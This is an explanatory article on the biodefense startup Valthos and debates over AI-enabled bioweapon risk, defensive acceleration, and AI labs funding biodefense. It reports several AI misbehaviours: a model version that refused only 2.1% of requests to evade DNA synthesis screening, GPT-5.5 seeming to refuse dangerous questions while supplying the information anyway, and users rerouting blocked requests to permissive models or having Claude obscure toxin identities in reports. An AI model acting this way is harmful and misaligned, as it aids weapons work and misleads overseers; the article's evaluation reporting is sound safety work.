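# Valthos in debates over AI-enabled bioweapons risk and defensive acceleration

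## What Valthos does and the threat it was founded to meet

Valthos is a New York startup that builds software for biodefense, the work of detecting dangerous natural or man-made disease agents and protecting people from them. Its software uses artificial intelligence (AI) to work out what a biological sequence does and to help update medicines against it. The company launched publicly on October 24, 2025 with $30 million from the OpenAI Startup Fund and two venture capital firms, Lux Capital and Founders Fund. It gets more attention than its size would suggest because it is central to disputes over whether biodefense can keep pace with attackers who use AI, and whether AI companies should fund defenses against dangers that their own models may increase.

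### Founders and funding

Kathleen McMahon, the chief executive, previously ran the life sciences business of Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers. Her co-founder, Tess van Stekelenburg, is a venture partner at Lux Capital with a background in computational neuroscience and biology. Van Stekelenburg had been looking for a biodefense company to invest in and ended up starting one with McMahon. PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats* reports that Lux counts Valthos as its own "incubation", meaning that the firm helped set up the company as well as investing in it. Built In's company profile, *Valthos*, gives 2024 as the founding year and says the founding team came from Palantir, DeepMind and two biomedical research centers, the Broad Institute and the Arc Institute. Nine people worked at Valthos at launch.

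The $30 million was the entire seed round, a startup's first substantial funding, and it came from all three investors. Built In's *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems* (2025) reports this correctly and names the three as joint leads. The headline of an Investing.com article, *OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding*, wrongly credits the full sum to OpenAI, and some commentators mistakenly call the round a Series A, the stage after seed. PYMNTS does not break down the sum by investor, so the size of OpenAI's stake is unclear.

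### How the software is supposed to work

The launch coverage explains the software's purpose better than how it works, but the outline is clear enough to follow from start to finish.

Valthos's work begins with biosurveillance, which means monitoring clinical, wastewater, air or other samples for signs of disease agents. The company's software combines data that governments and commercial firms already gather, including air and wastewater monitoring, as the launch-day news report *OpenAI backs a new venture trying to thwart AI bio attacks* describes. Valthos does not collect the samples itself. Sequencing a sewage sample produces a huge file of genetic fragments, nearly all from harmless organisms, and somebody has to find the few that matter.

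The next step is what Valthos calls characterizing a sequence. An exact match to a known pathogen is easy to characterize, but a fragment that resembles a known virus with some changes is harder, because an analyst wants to know whether the changes affect how the virus spreads, how sick it makes people, or whether existing antibodies still recognize it. AI models trained on large collections of genetic and protein data can estimate some of this before anyone grows the virus in a laboratory.

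The software is then meant to forecast how the pathogen will change over the coming weeks, a feature that TBPN Digest's *Valthos raises $30M from Founders Fund, Lux Capital, and OpenAI* (2025) highlights from an interview with McMahon. Health authorities make a similar but slower forecast each year when they choose strains for the flu vaccine. Such forecasts probably work best on viruses that scientists have already observed spreading and mutating, because there is past data to learn from. Valthos exists to handle engineered viruses, which would have no such data, at least in their first weeks.

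In the last step, the software is supposed to take a forecast and compute which designs for medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, antibodies and diagnostics) are likely to work, so that laboratories can focus on the promising ones. Valthos plans to leave manufacturing and distribution to partners such as pharmaceutical companies. The company's phrase about updating medicines "in real time" can apply only to their design, because making, testing and approving a drug take longer.

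McMahon argues that to deter an attack, a country has to know that one is happening, update its countermeasures and deploy them fast, because an attacker who expects the attack to fail has less reason to try. She also thinks the United States is focusing on the wrong shortage. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, the country has biological surveillance but lacks the operational capability to respond to what it finds. If she is right, adding another sensor would help less than interpreting data from the existing ones better and acting on the results. Valthos offers the interpretation and part of the response, but relies on others to deploy the countermeasures.

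### The public record since launch

Deterrence of this sort also requires attackers to believe in the defense, so it would help Valthos to show that its software works, but little public evidence has appeared. Built In's November 2025 article covers plans to scale up the software and hire engineers, and Built In's company profile lists ten employees. VCBacked's funding database entry, *Valthos*, lists only the October 2025 seed round. None of these sources mentions a contract, named customer, product result or second round.

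That silence is weak evidence, because databases lag and a company that sells to governments may have reasons to keep its contracts quiet. But outsiders still have nothing to check. This is a bit surprising for the forecasting feature, since testing it doesn't require a biological attack. Valthos could publish a prediction about an ordinary circulating virus and compare it with what the virus did over the next few weeks. For now, the case for the company rests on its plans, the people it has hired, and the threat it describes.

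### Does AI raise the risk?

Valthos described that threat in its launch post, writing, "Today, it's faster to weaponize biology than to advance new cures." OpenAI, its investor, has made similar warnings. The claim is usually illustrated with an amateur attacker. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Backs a New Venture Trying to Thwart AI Bio-Attacks* opens with a terrorist "without much training" who uses an AI program to engineer a supervirus, and reports that this scenario keeps McMahon up at night. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy percent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years, and the experts named the lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states as the chief threat.

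The dispute is about uplift, the added ability that a tool such as an AI model gives someone trying to do a task, here causing biological harm, compared with what they could do without it. Any figure for uplift applies only to a particular kind of user, a particular task and a particular alternative, which is usually an internet search. For example, a model that can recite a textbook gives almost no uplift to a person who owns the textbook, while one that can diagnose a failing experiment might help a working scientist a good deal but be useless to someone who has never worked in a lab.

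*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that directly measured how AI affects beginners' performance. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups were trained only in safety and, for four hours, in how to use AI. They received goals without protocols and had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

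The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core workflow, a model of how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

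The AI group still had numerically higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a slightly lower success rate to somewhat more than a doubling. AI seems to have helped beginners get started and get through routine procedures, but it did not get them through the whole process.

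One reason is that the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents on the DNA assembly task, and beginners would struggle to notice. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI lost faith in it, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

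The trial had nine completions in total, so one person's result could change the headline comparison. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and they later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and their contemporaries, with GPT-5 arriving partway through, and several generations of models have come out since. Most important for applying the result to late 2026, the participants were novices. A trained biologist can spot a wrong reagent, ask a sharper question and throw away a bad answer, so the errors that stopped the novices would hinder a professional much less. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate worst-case risk from frontier models. Other limitations point toward less danger. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials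 and tested the steps separately, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain both and carry out the steps in sequence.

### Newer models and trained users

SecureBio, which evaluates AI models for biological risk, maintains the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. In April 2026 it found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. By December, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That version did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two other tests, one of molecular biology and one of very specialized knowledge, and SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological capability.

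The Hong trial is a good reason not to read 61% against 21.6% as a measure of danger. The researchers chose their models partly for their scores on this same test, and the models already outscored experts on benchmarks of that kind, but the beginners still gained little from them. A rising score more plausibly means that a model has become more useful to people who know what to ask. SecureBio's virologists came to a similar view after about 22 hours of conversation with the GPT-5.5 versions. They thought the model's tendency to refuse practical details would probably limit uplift for novices, while its high-level research advice might still help experienced people.

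Refusals are also not fully dependable, and can nearly disappear between one model and the next. SecureBio, an outside tester, asks models for help evading DNA synthesis screening, the checks that sellers of made-to-order DNA run on orders and customers. With external filters switched off, earlier pre-release versions of OpenAI's models had refused every such request, but SecureBio reported that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra it tested this way refused only 2.1% of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full production safeguards had refused all along, so the public was never exposed to the lapse.

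Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two formal thresholds for chemical and biological risk, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, according to that model's system card of September 2026. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would detect a step change in advance.

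The gap between the two thresholds leaves room for a lot of uplift. In the system card for an earlier model, which survives in a copy titled *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision much less clear than for previous models and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It is striking that a company volunteered this, though it is a developer's judgment about its own product and no published trial with trained scientists supports it. Anthropic has responded with trusted access, giving a restricted model only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model.

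### Five cases from Anthropic's platform

Well-resourced users of roughly this kind appear in Anthropic's September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases of biological work that the company found troubling. Anthropic believes that no private company had published such evidence before.

In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be carried out by a military research institute, would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later rebuilt the service to send sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. In the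 second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters restricted that work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company rates the help as limited and mostly clerical.

The filters blocked much less in the other three cases. A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A state-supported researcher built a catalog of venom toxins and a system for optimizing them, with painkillers as a stated aim. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through by design. They are meant to keep novices from learning about known catastrophic weapons, and all three projects were dual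 use, meaning they could serve beneficial or harmful ends.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic is more guarded than that headline. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they meant harm or treat the cases as a sign of an imminent threat. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It has understandably withheld the countries, the institutions and many technical details, so outsiders mostly have to rely on its account.

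The cases show that trained scientists in state-linked laboratories want American AI models for research on dangerous agents, and that some go to considerable trouble to get them. They don't show how much the models speed up that research, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have managed without Claude. The trial had a comparison group, but it didn't test scientists like these.

Valthos has a harder job if AI is more likely to help professionals than lone amateurs. Chikungunya circulates naturally, and Anthropic points out that a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. Software that can read an unfamiliar sequence and flag odd changes might help there. It would be less useful in the toxin cases, because a purified toxin does not spread from person to person and carries little or no genetic material to sequence. Wastewater monitoring would therefore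 be a poor way to find one.

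## The case for defensive acceleration, and the doubt that biodefense can keep pace

Valthos is trying to improve defenses against bioweapons faster than attackers can improve the weapons. This strategy is a form of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, the view that society should advance technologies that protect people faster than those that help attackers. In biology, the main doubt about it is whether the defenses can arrive in time. AI can suggest a vaccine design within hours, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer the vaccine.

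### Buterin's original idea

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, named defensive acceleration in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding to "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, who wanted technology in general to advance as fast as possible. Buterin agreed that delay does great harm, and pointed out that a century of gains in life expectancy outweighs even the deaths from two world wars. But he also thought AI was unusually dangerous, so he proposed choosing which technologies to speed up. He traced the core of this proposal to "differential technology development", an older principle from the effective altruism movement.

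The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" means that some technologies should advance faster than others. Buterin thinks easy defense and political freedom support each other. Switzerland can leave a lot of power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Similarly, a society that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to go after people for spreading a disease.

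His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), gives two reasons for preferring this to general restraint. Slowing everything down delays technologies that have mostly been very good for people, and it is unstable because whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing gets ahead. He is also wary of centralized safety measures because the people running them can cause the danger themselves. His example is COVID-19, which he thinks government-funded virus research may have started.

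The biological defenses Buterin names are mostly physical and fairly simple. They include air filters, far-UVC lamps (ultraviolet lights that kill airborne germs), masks, cheap rapid tests, wastewater monitoring and open-source vaccines. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall, pays for many such projects and requires them to be open source. Buterin wants locally made vaccines or other preventive medicines to be available around the world within a month of a pandemic's start.

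In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks, but filtered air has already slowed the virus, and it dies out once 60% of people wear a mask when their pocket air tester detects it and stay home when they test positive. The vaccine is more of a backup, so the essay is awkward to cite in support of a company that works on detection and medicines.

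He also accepts some restraint. The criticism he found most compelling was that very powerful AI might be only a few years away, too soon to build all of these defenses. In response, he proposed legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He calls both measures stopgaps to buy time for defense.

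Others have since adopted the idea with less emphasis on decentralization. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, promoted a startup program called "def/acc" at the company builder Entrepreneur First. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity, ranks defensive acceleration above both access controls and model guardrails because he doubts that guardrails will last, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. But the slogan is easy to agree with, as Moulange's own essay warns in its title, *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*.

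### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, never uses the term d/acc, but its reasoning is similar. OpenAI expects AI's biological abilities to keep spreading, so it wants to build the strongest defensive uses with trusted partners before "less responsible actors" can use similar abilities for harm.

Under the five-part plan, OpenAI would give vetted defenders access to its stronger biology models, starting with a program called Rosalind Biodefense. It would also help develop medical countermeasures, build early-warning systems, improve diagnostics and emergency response, and measure the results. The early-warning work could include metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample so that analysts can find unknown agents as well as listed ones. OpenAI also mentions respirators and clean-air technology, so it shares some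 of Buterin's interest in physical defenses.

OpenAI and Buterin differ mainly on who gets the tools. OpenAI would choose the defenders, monitor how they use the tools, and keep the power to narrow or revoke access. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge, and he describes defense without decentralization as a departure from d/acc.

OpenAI acknowledges the limits of software in its plan. "Biology is physical", it writes, and progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and clinics. The company asks governments to fund much of that capacity. But the plan sets no deadlines or numerical targets, so it would be hard to show that the strategy was failing.

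### Where Valthos fits

Valthos does not appear to have adopted the d/acc label. The launch statements quoted by PYMNTS don't include it, although McMahon expressed urgency in them, calling the work "a race" and adding that "we're running out of time". The label is also missing from the company description in *Project Biosecurity, Inc*, an entry in the directory of MTEC, a medical technology consortium. That description gives Valthos's aim as reading and shaping biological evolution in cancers and the immune system as well as in viruses.

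Valthos clearly fits the "defense" part of Buterin's idea, but not the "decentralization" part. It sells to governments and life sciences companies, and in April 2026 startups.gallery listed a Valthos opening for a "forward deployed engineer", Palantir's title for an engineer who works closely with a customer. Buterin complains that most leading vaccine projects are proprietary, which he thinks reduces public trust in them.

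There is a decent argument for keeping Valthos's software closed, though. Buterin favors tools that are inherently better at protecting than destroying. An air filter is one, but a model that predicts whether a changed virus will escape existing antibodies is dual use, and publishing it could help attackers. Access to such software needs some control, so Valthos is much closer to OpenAI's version of defensive acceleration than to Buterin's.

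### Why defense might keep up

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) makes a careful case for optimism. Kaelber works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how natural viruses jump between species. He disagrees with people who expect AI to invent a civilization-ending supervirus and with biologists who dismiss the danger. He thinks AI already helps moderately skilled people change existing viruses in harmful ways, but can't invent a new virus from nothing or replace the laboratory supplies an attacker needs.

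If that is right, the near-term threat looks a lot like those biodefense already faces, including natural pandemics and traditional weapons programs. Kaelber concludes that the "cornerstone" of defense is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. This is encouraging because researchers can do much of the work years before an attack, including studying a known family of viruses, developing vaccines against it and starting safety trials.

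Kaelber also thinks that AI biology tools are "on track to deliver cures before harms", unlike nuclear fission, which produced a bomb before a power plant. His evidence is the rising share of computer-designed proteins that work in laboratory tests. For proteins designed to bind to a chosen target, he says the best success rate rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to one in two in 2025. A team that once needed to test about a thousand designs to find a good one might now need to test two. That saves laboratory and computing time, which is important for a company like Valthos that wants to send laboratories only its most promising designs.

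The same figures also worry him, because a small team with bad intentions needs fewer tests too. But defenders can use the tools openly, hiring experts, ordering materials, sharing data and running clinical trials, while an attacker has to do everything in secret. As an example of openness, the National Academy of Medicine's *AI-Enabled Protein Design* cites a nanoparticle vaccine that the University of Washington designed and licensed royalty-free to the manufacturer SK Biosciences. The design was one of three freely shared advances that led to some of the earliest COVID-19 vaccines. In the Hong trial, beginners with AI did no better than those without it at completing the core workflow, so physical skill still seems to limit some attackers.

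Defensive tools are also useful when nobody attacks. In *Rising biosecurity threats make shared science and technology critical for pandemic preparedness*, Ghani lists climate change, habitat loss and drug-resistant microbes among the causes of growing biological risk. Software that helps with ordinary outbreaks is used regularly, so its users find out whether it works before an emergency.

The weak point in Kaelber's argument is the word "cures". AI may well produce many successful medicines before it contributes to a serious attack, but a treatment for Huntington's disease would not help against an unfamiliar virus. Biodefense planners need the right countermeasure to be ready when a particular agent appears.

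### Why it might fall behind

Valthos said at its launch that weaponizing biology is now faster than advancing new cures, which implies that defenders start behind. This is partly because attackers do not have to prove that a product is safe, find the right dose or win a regulator's approval. Better design software would leave most of that gap in place.

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI will widen the gap between biological attack and defense. They wrote the strategy for BlueDot Impact, which trains and funds people to work on biosecurity. They say that AI advice and biological design tools might improve at the pace of Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but that the physical infrastructure of defense won't. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* makes the same argument,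 roughly estimating that an AI-assisted attacker might design a pathogen in weeks, while getting respirators to a country's critical workers takes months.

This comparison is a bit unfair, because it sets the attacker's design work against the defender's physical work, and attackers need laboratories and materials too. A better argument is that the defender's physical bottlenecks are much larger. A contagious agent multiplies by itself after release, while a defender may have to make and deliver a separate dose for every person at risk.

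The attacker also picks the time and the agent, so a defender has to prepare for many possibilities. An attacking state can even prepare its own population first. Scharfman and Strahle note that the Soviet Union stockpiled vaccines for its people while it ran a huge secret weapons program. That weakens McMahon's hope of deterring attacks, at least by a state that expects its own people to be safe.

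The disagreement between the two camps depends partly on how dangerous an engineered agent could be. Scharfman and Strahle think engineering could overcome the trade-offs that limit natural pathogens, so they treat the worst natural pathogens as the minimum of what is possible. Epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina is more doubtful in an article that Portside republished as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She writes that very lethal viruses usually spread less well, and that overcoming this is possible but very hard. If she is right, preparing for known viruses covers most of the problem, but if Scharfman and Strahle are right, Kaelber's "cornerstone" could miss the worst cases.

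People who fear those cases tend to trust new medicines less. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), warns that rapid vaccines and ordinary N95 masks would "reliably fail" against the most lethal and contagious pandemics. It recommends much better protective equipment for the workers who provide food, water, power and law enforcement. *Focus on broad and passive defense technologies* makes a similar case for air filtration and far-UVC, which work even if nobody has noticed an outbreak. It also includes the counterargument that no law of physics prevents someone from developing and deploying a vaccine within a day. That is true but not very reassuring, because people take time to build immunity after vaccination, and trials need time to observe them.

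PopVax, Buterin's favorite vaccine project, shows how slow the physical steps can be. It was already on his list of Balvi-funded work in November 2023. MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026) reported in March that PopVax's AI-built COVID-19 vaccine was still on its way to clinical trials in Australia. AI design didn't remove the wait, though this case is a poor guide to the fastest possible response because an emergency would bring more money and urgency.

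### How much a faster design step would help

The best-known target for a fast response is the 100 Days Mission of CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development. Ghani describes the goal as developing safe, effective and accessible vaccines within 100 days of spotting a new pandemic threat. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) introduces a joint study with CEPI and RAND Europe of how defense and health agencies could cooperate to meet that target. In February, Nemer, Yazdanpanah and Grais (2026) called 100-day readiness "doubtful" in *When the next global health crisis strikes, will we be ready*.

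A company like Valthos could help the response to an outbreak begin sooner. As an illustration, if cases double every 5 days with nothing to slow them, acting 14 days sooner means about one-seventh as many cases when the response begins, because 14 days contain 2.8 doublings and 2 to the power of 2.8 is about 7.

Suppose a response takes 100 days, including 14 days to design the countermeasure, and AI cuts the design step to an hour. About 86 days remain, enough for cases to double 17 times. The table shows how many cases there would be when the response takes effect for each case on the day authorities would originally have identified the threat.

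| Change to the response | Days of spread | Doubling time | Cases per original case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 100 | 5 days | about 1,050,000 |
| Design takes an hour | 86 | 5 days | about 150,000 |
| Design takes an hour and detection comes 14 days sooner | 72 | 5 days | about 22,000 |
| No faster response, but spread slows by half | 100 | 10 days | about 1,000 |

The comparison is useful even though real outbreaks don't grow this steadily, because people change their behavior and become immune. In this example, faster design prevents many cases, and each day saved through earlier detection prevents just as many as a day saved in design. Slowing the spread with masks and clean air helps far more than either, and would also give the factories time to catch up.

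The example probably also overstates the time Valthos could save on vaccine design. In *Defending Against the Next Bioweapon* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Coller notes that scientists can already design the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence. He considers early detection one of the main difficulties. Valthos might save more time on antibodies and other drugs, where laboratories often have to work through many candidates.

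### What Valthos could shorten, and how to tell

Valthos could plausibly shorten the time it takes to recognize a threat after sequencing a sample and to choose or update a design, and reduce the number of laboratory rounds needed to find one that works. Its forecasts might also help health agencies pick which countermeasures to develop in advance, which could shorten a later response by months. The company can do little about trials, or about manufacturing and distribution, which it leaves to partners.

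Several measurements would show whether defense is gaining. Health agencies could add harmless made-up sequences to surveillance data and record how many days analysts take to flag them and how many false alarms they raise. Laboratories could publish the share of AI-designed countermeasures that work and report the ones that fail. Natural outbreaks and practice runs could show how long it takes to go from the first sequence to a tested product, and then to enough doses for the people at risk. For the slower, physical defenses, governments could count the essential workers who have good respirators and the public buildings with clean air.

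OpenAI's plan rightly calls for measuring both misuse risk and defensive benefit. The attackers' side is harder to measure, but researchers could repeat trials like Hong's with each new generation of models and include trained scientists doing safe stand-in tasks. Defense would be falling behind if AI kept reducing the skill and time needed for those tasks while the full response time stayed about the same. That could happen even if Valthos's software worked perfectly, because a design that is ready in an hour may still wait months for a trial and a factory.

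## The criticism that AI labs fund defenses against risks they raise

OpenAI is helping to fund defenses against a danger that it says its own models may increase. Critics object to this for several reasons, some of which apply to Valthos much more than others.

### What OpenAI warned of, and what it then funded

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology. Its safety rules define a High model as one that could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it is confident that it has reduced the risks enough. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that being right 99% of the time was not enough and that the company needed "near perfection" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns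 its future models will have a higher risk*).

A month later, in July 2025, OpenAI gave its first High label to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out multi-step research. Teran explains in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that this was a precaution, without definitive evidence of the risk. That autumn the OpenAI Startup Fund backed Valthos, and OpenAI led a funding round for Red Queen Bio, which develops defenses using AI and laboratory experiments.

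OpenAI had practically announced these investments in June, when it wrote that safety and security would "pencil out for investors" and that it would help speed this up. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later argued that one of the best ways to reduce the risk "is more technology", according to Seetharaman's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*. Speaking about Valthos, he called for "a system of countervailing technologies", GMX reports.

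None of the critics discussed here was writing about Valthos. Jeff Kaufman and his readers were arguing about a grant to SecureBio, David Manheim about the OpenAI Foundation's budget, and Mikhail Samin about Red Queen Bio. Their arguments need some adjusting to apply to Valthos, and one barely applies.

### Should OpenAI build the capability at all?

Kaufman leads SecureBio's detection division, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. In an August 2026 essay, he explained why it had accepted $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The discussions began in May 2025 with Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. When Kaufman shared his notes with colleagues, their main response was "maybe start with not making models that can do that?"

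Kaufman considered this criticism fair in many ways, because OpenAI was worsening problems that SecureBio was trying to solve. But he replied that the risk would have remained even if OpenAI alone had stopped, since other firms were advancing quickly and had strong commercial reasons to continue.

That is a good argument for building defenses, but a weaker one for continuing to build the models. If OpenAI is ahead of some competitors, a pause would still give defenders extra time and might make a wider agreement to slow down easier to reach. Kaufman doesn't really disagree, since he calls the race a coordination problem and thinks regulation matters more than pressing individual firms.

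Unlike most charities, the OpenAI Foundation could also, at least on paper, order OpenAI to hold back a dangerous model. Paying SecureBio to catch outbreaks sooner is no substitute for using that power. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), a special class of stock gives the foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the articles of incorporation do not define.

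This objection is mostly irrelevant to Valthos, because its software could help with natural outbreaks and with attackers who use another company's model, regardless of what OpenAI should have done.

Samin's more specific complaint was that a company founded for defense might create new dangers itself. In November 2025 he asked whether Red Queen Bio had laboratory equipment that could produce viruses, whether it was automating that equipment, and whether OpenAI's models would have access to it. Hannu Rajaniemi, a co-founder, called Samin's post inaccurate and said the company worked in safe model systems and within set boundaries. He added that he too worried about AI directly controlling automated laboratories.

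Samin complained that the company still had not answered his specific questions and that it was unclear whether it did gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or contagious. Some readers thought that a startup under public attack had little reason to engage, and that he had offered no evidence of wrongdoing. They have a point, but a company in this field could answer questions about oversight without revealing anything hazardous. Valthos is less exposed to this criticism because it describes itself as a software company, though its forecasting software is still dual use.

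### Does the money buy cover?

Kaufman's largest concern about his own grant was that it could give OpenAI political cover. The company could point to the grant as proof that it was doing something, face less outside pressure, and so avoid more burdensome steps that would reduce the risk more. He also thought developers might relax their safeguards if they believed the world was better defended. He considered this effect real but small, because earlier detection would prevent only part of the harm from an attack and would cover only one of several routes to a catastrophe. He expected reputation, law and conscience to have more influence on how companies behave.

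One commenter answered that OpenAI had been too reckless for anyone to rely on those forces, and that SecureBio might be giving the company license to push biological capabilities forward. Kaufman agreed that OpenAI had been reckless and that the forces he had listed were not currently strong enough. But he asked how the grant could make things worse if the company was already going as fast as it could, and said the grant was negligible compared with the commercial pressures.

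This is a good reply to the worry about relaxed safeguards, but it doesn't work as well against the worry about political cover. A grant can affect legislators and journalists without changing anyone's mind inside OpenAI. If legislators would otherwise have imposed a useful restriction, the company gains even though its intentions haven't changed.

Valthos may be better for OpenAI's image than SecureBio, since some coverage gives OpenAI more credit than it earned. The Miami Herald wrongly attributes the whole $30 million to OpenAI, as does an Investing.com headline. But no public evidence shows that OpenAI has used Valthos to argue against regulation.

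### Will recipients soften their criticism?

This objection is most serious for SecureBio, because its AI team tests OpenAI's models before release and the OpenAI Foundation, which is closely tied to the company, funds its detection team. Kaufman notes that the Foundation and the company have almost identical boards and that the Foundation's endowment is a stake of about a quarter in the company. Other nonprofits are worried about the Foundation's independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

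SecureBio says it may spend the grant only on detection and that the terms don't limit what any part of the organization can publish. Its AI team has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. Kaufman adds that the money is kept in a separate account and that nobody in his division reviews the AI team's evaluations before they are published.

The team's behavior is better evidence of its independence than its rules are. In April 2026, while the grant was pending, it reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then supplied the information through a closely related answer. After the grant, it published its finding that refusals had lapsed almost completely in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator trying to please OpenAI would probably have left both results out. But outsiders can't see criticisms that nobody wrote down, and Kaufman worries more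 about a gradual drift toward generosity than about an explicit demand.

He also thinks developers' control over their own evaluations is a bigger problem than the grant. Developers usually pay for these evaluations and, worse in his view, choose which evaluators get access and on what terms. An evaluator that writes a harsh report could lose its chance to test the next model. A law requiring access would address this in a way that returning the $17.2 million would not.

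The commenter suggested that several years of funding up front would have given SecureBio more independence. Kaufman replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year and admitted that this might have been a mistake. He estimated that refusing all OpenAI-linked money would have delayed the work by about six months. Refusing money connected to any AI company, including donations from Anthropic employees and probably grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, would have made fundraising extremely hard. With so few other donors, the field has trouble staying independent even if each grant has good terms.

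A funder can also skew debate by choosing groups that already think well of it, which is harder to detect than a recipient changing its position. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, is a possible example. It was among 14 organizations chosen to share $1 million from OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, dates the announcement to August 17. Teran, who works for NTI, had praised ChatGPT agent's safeguards about a year earlier, while asking how well they would resist attempts to bypass them. The later grant can't have bought that praise.

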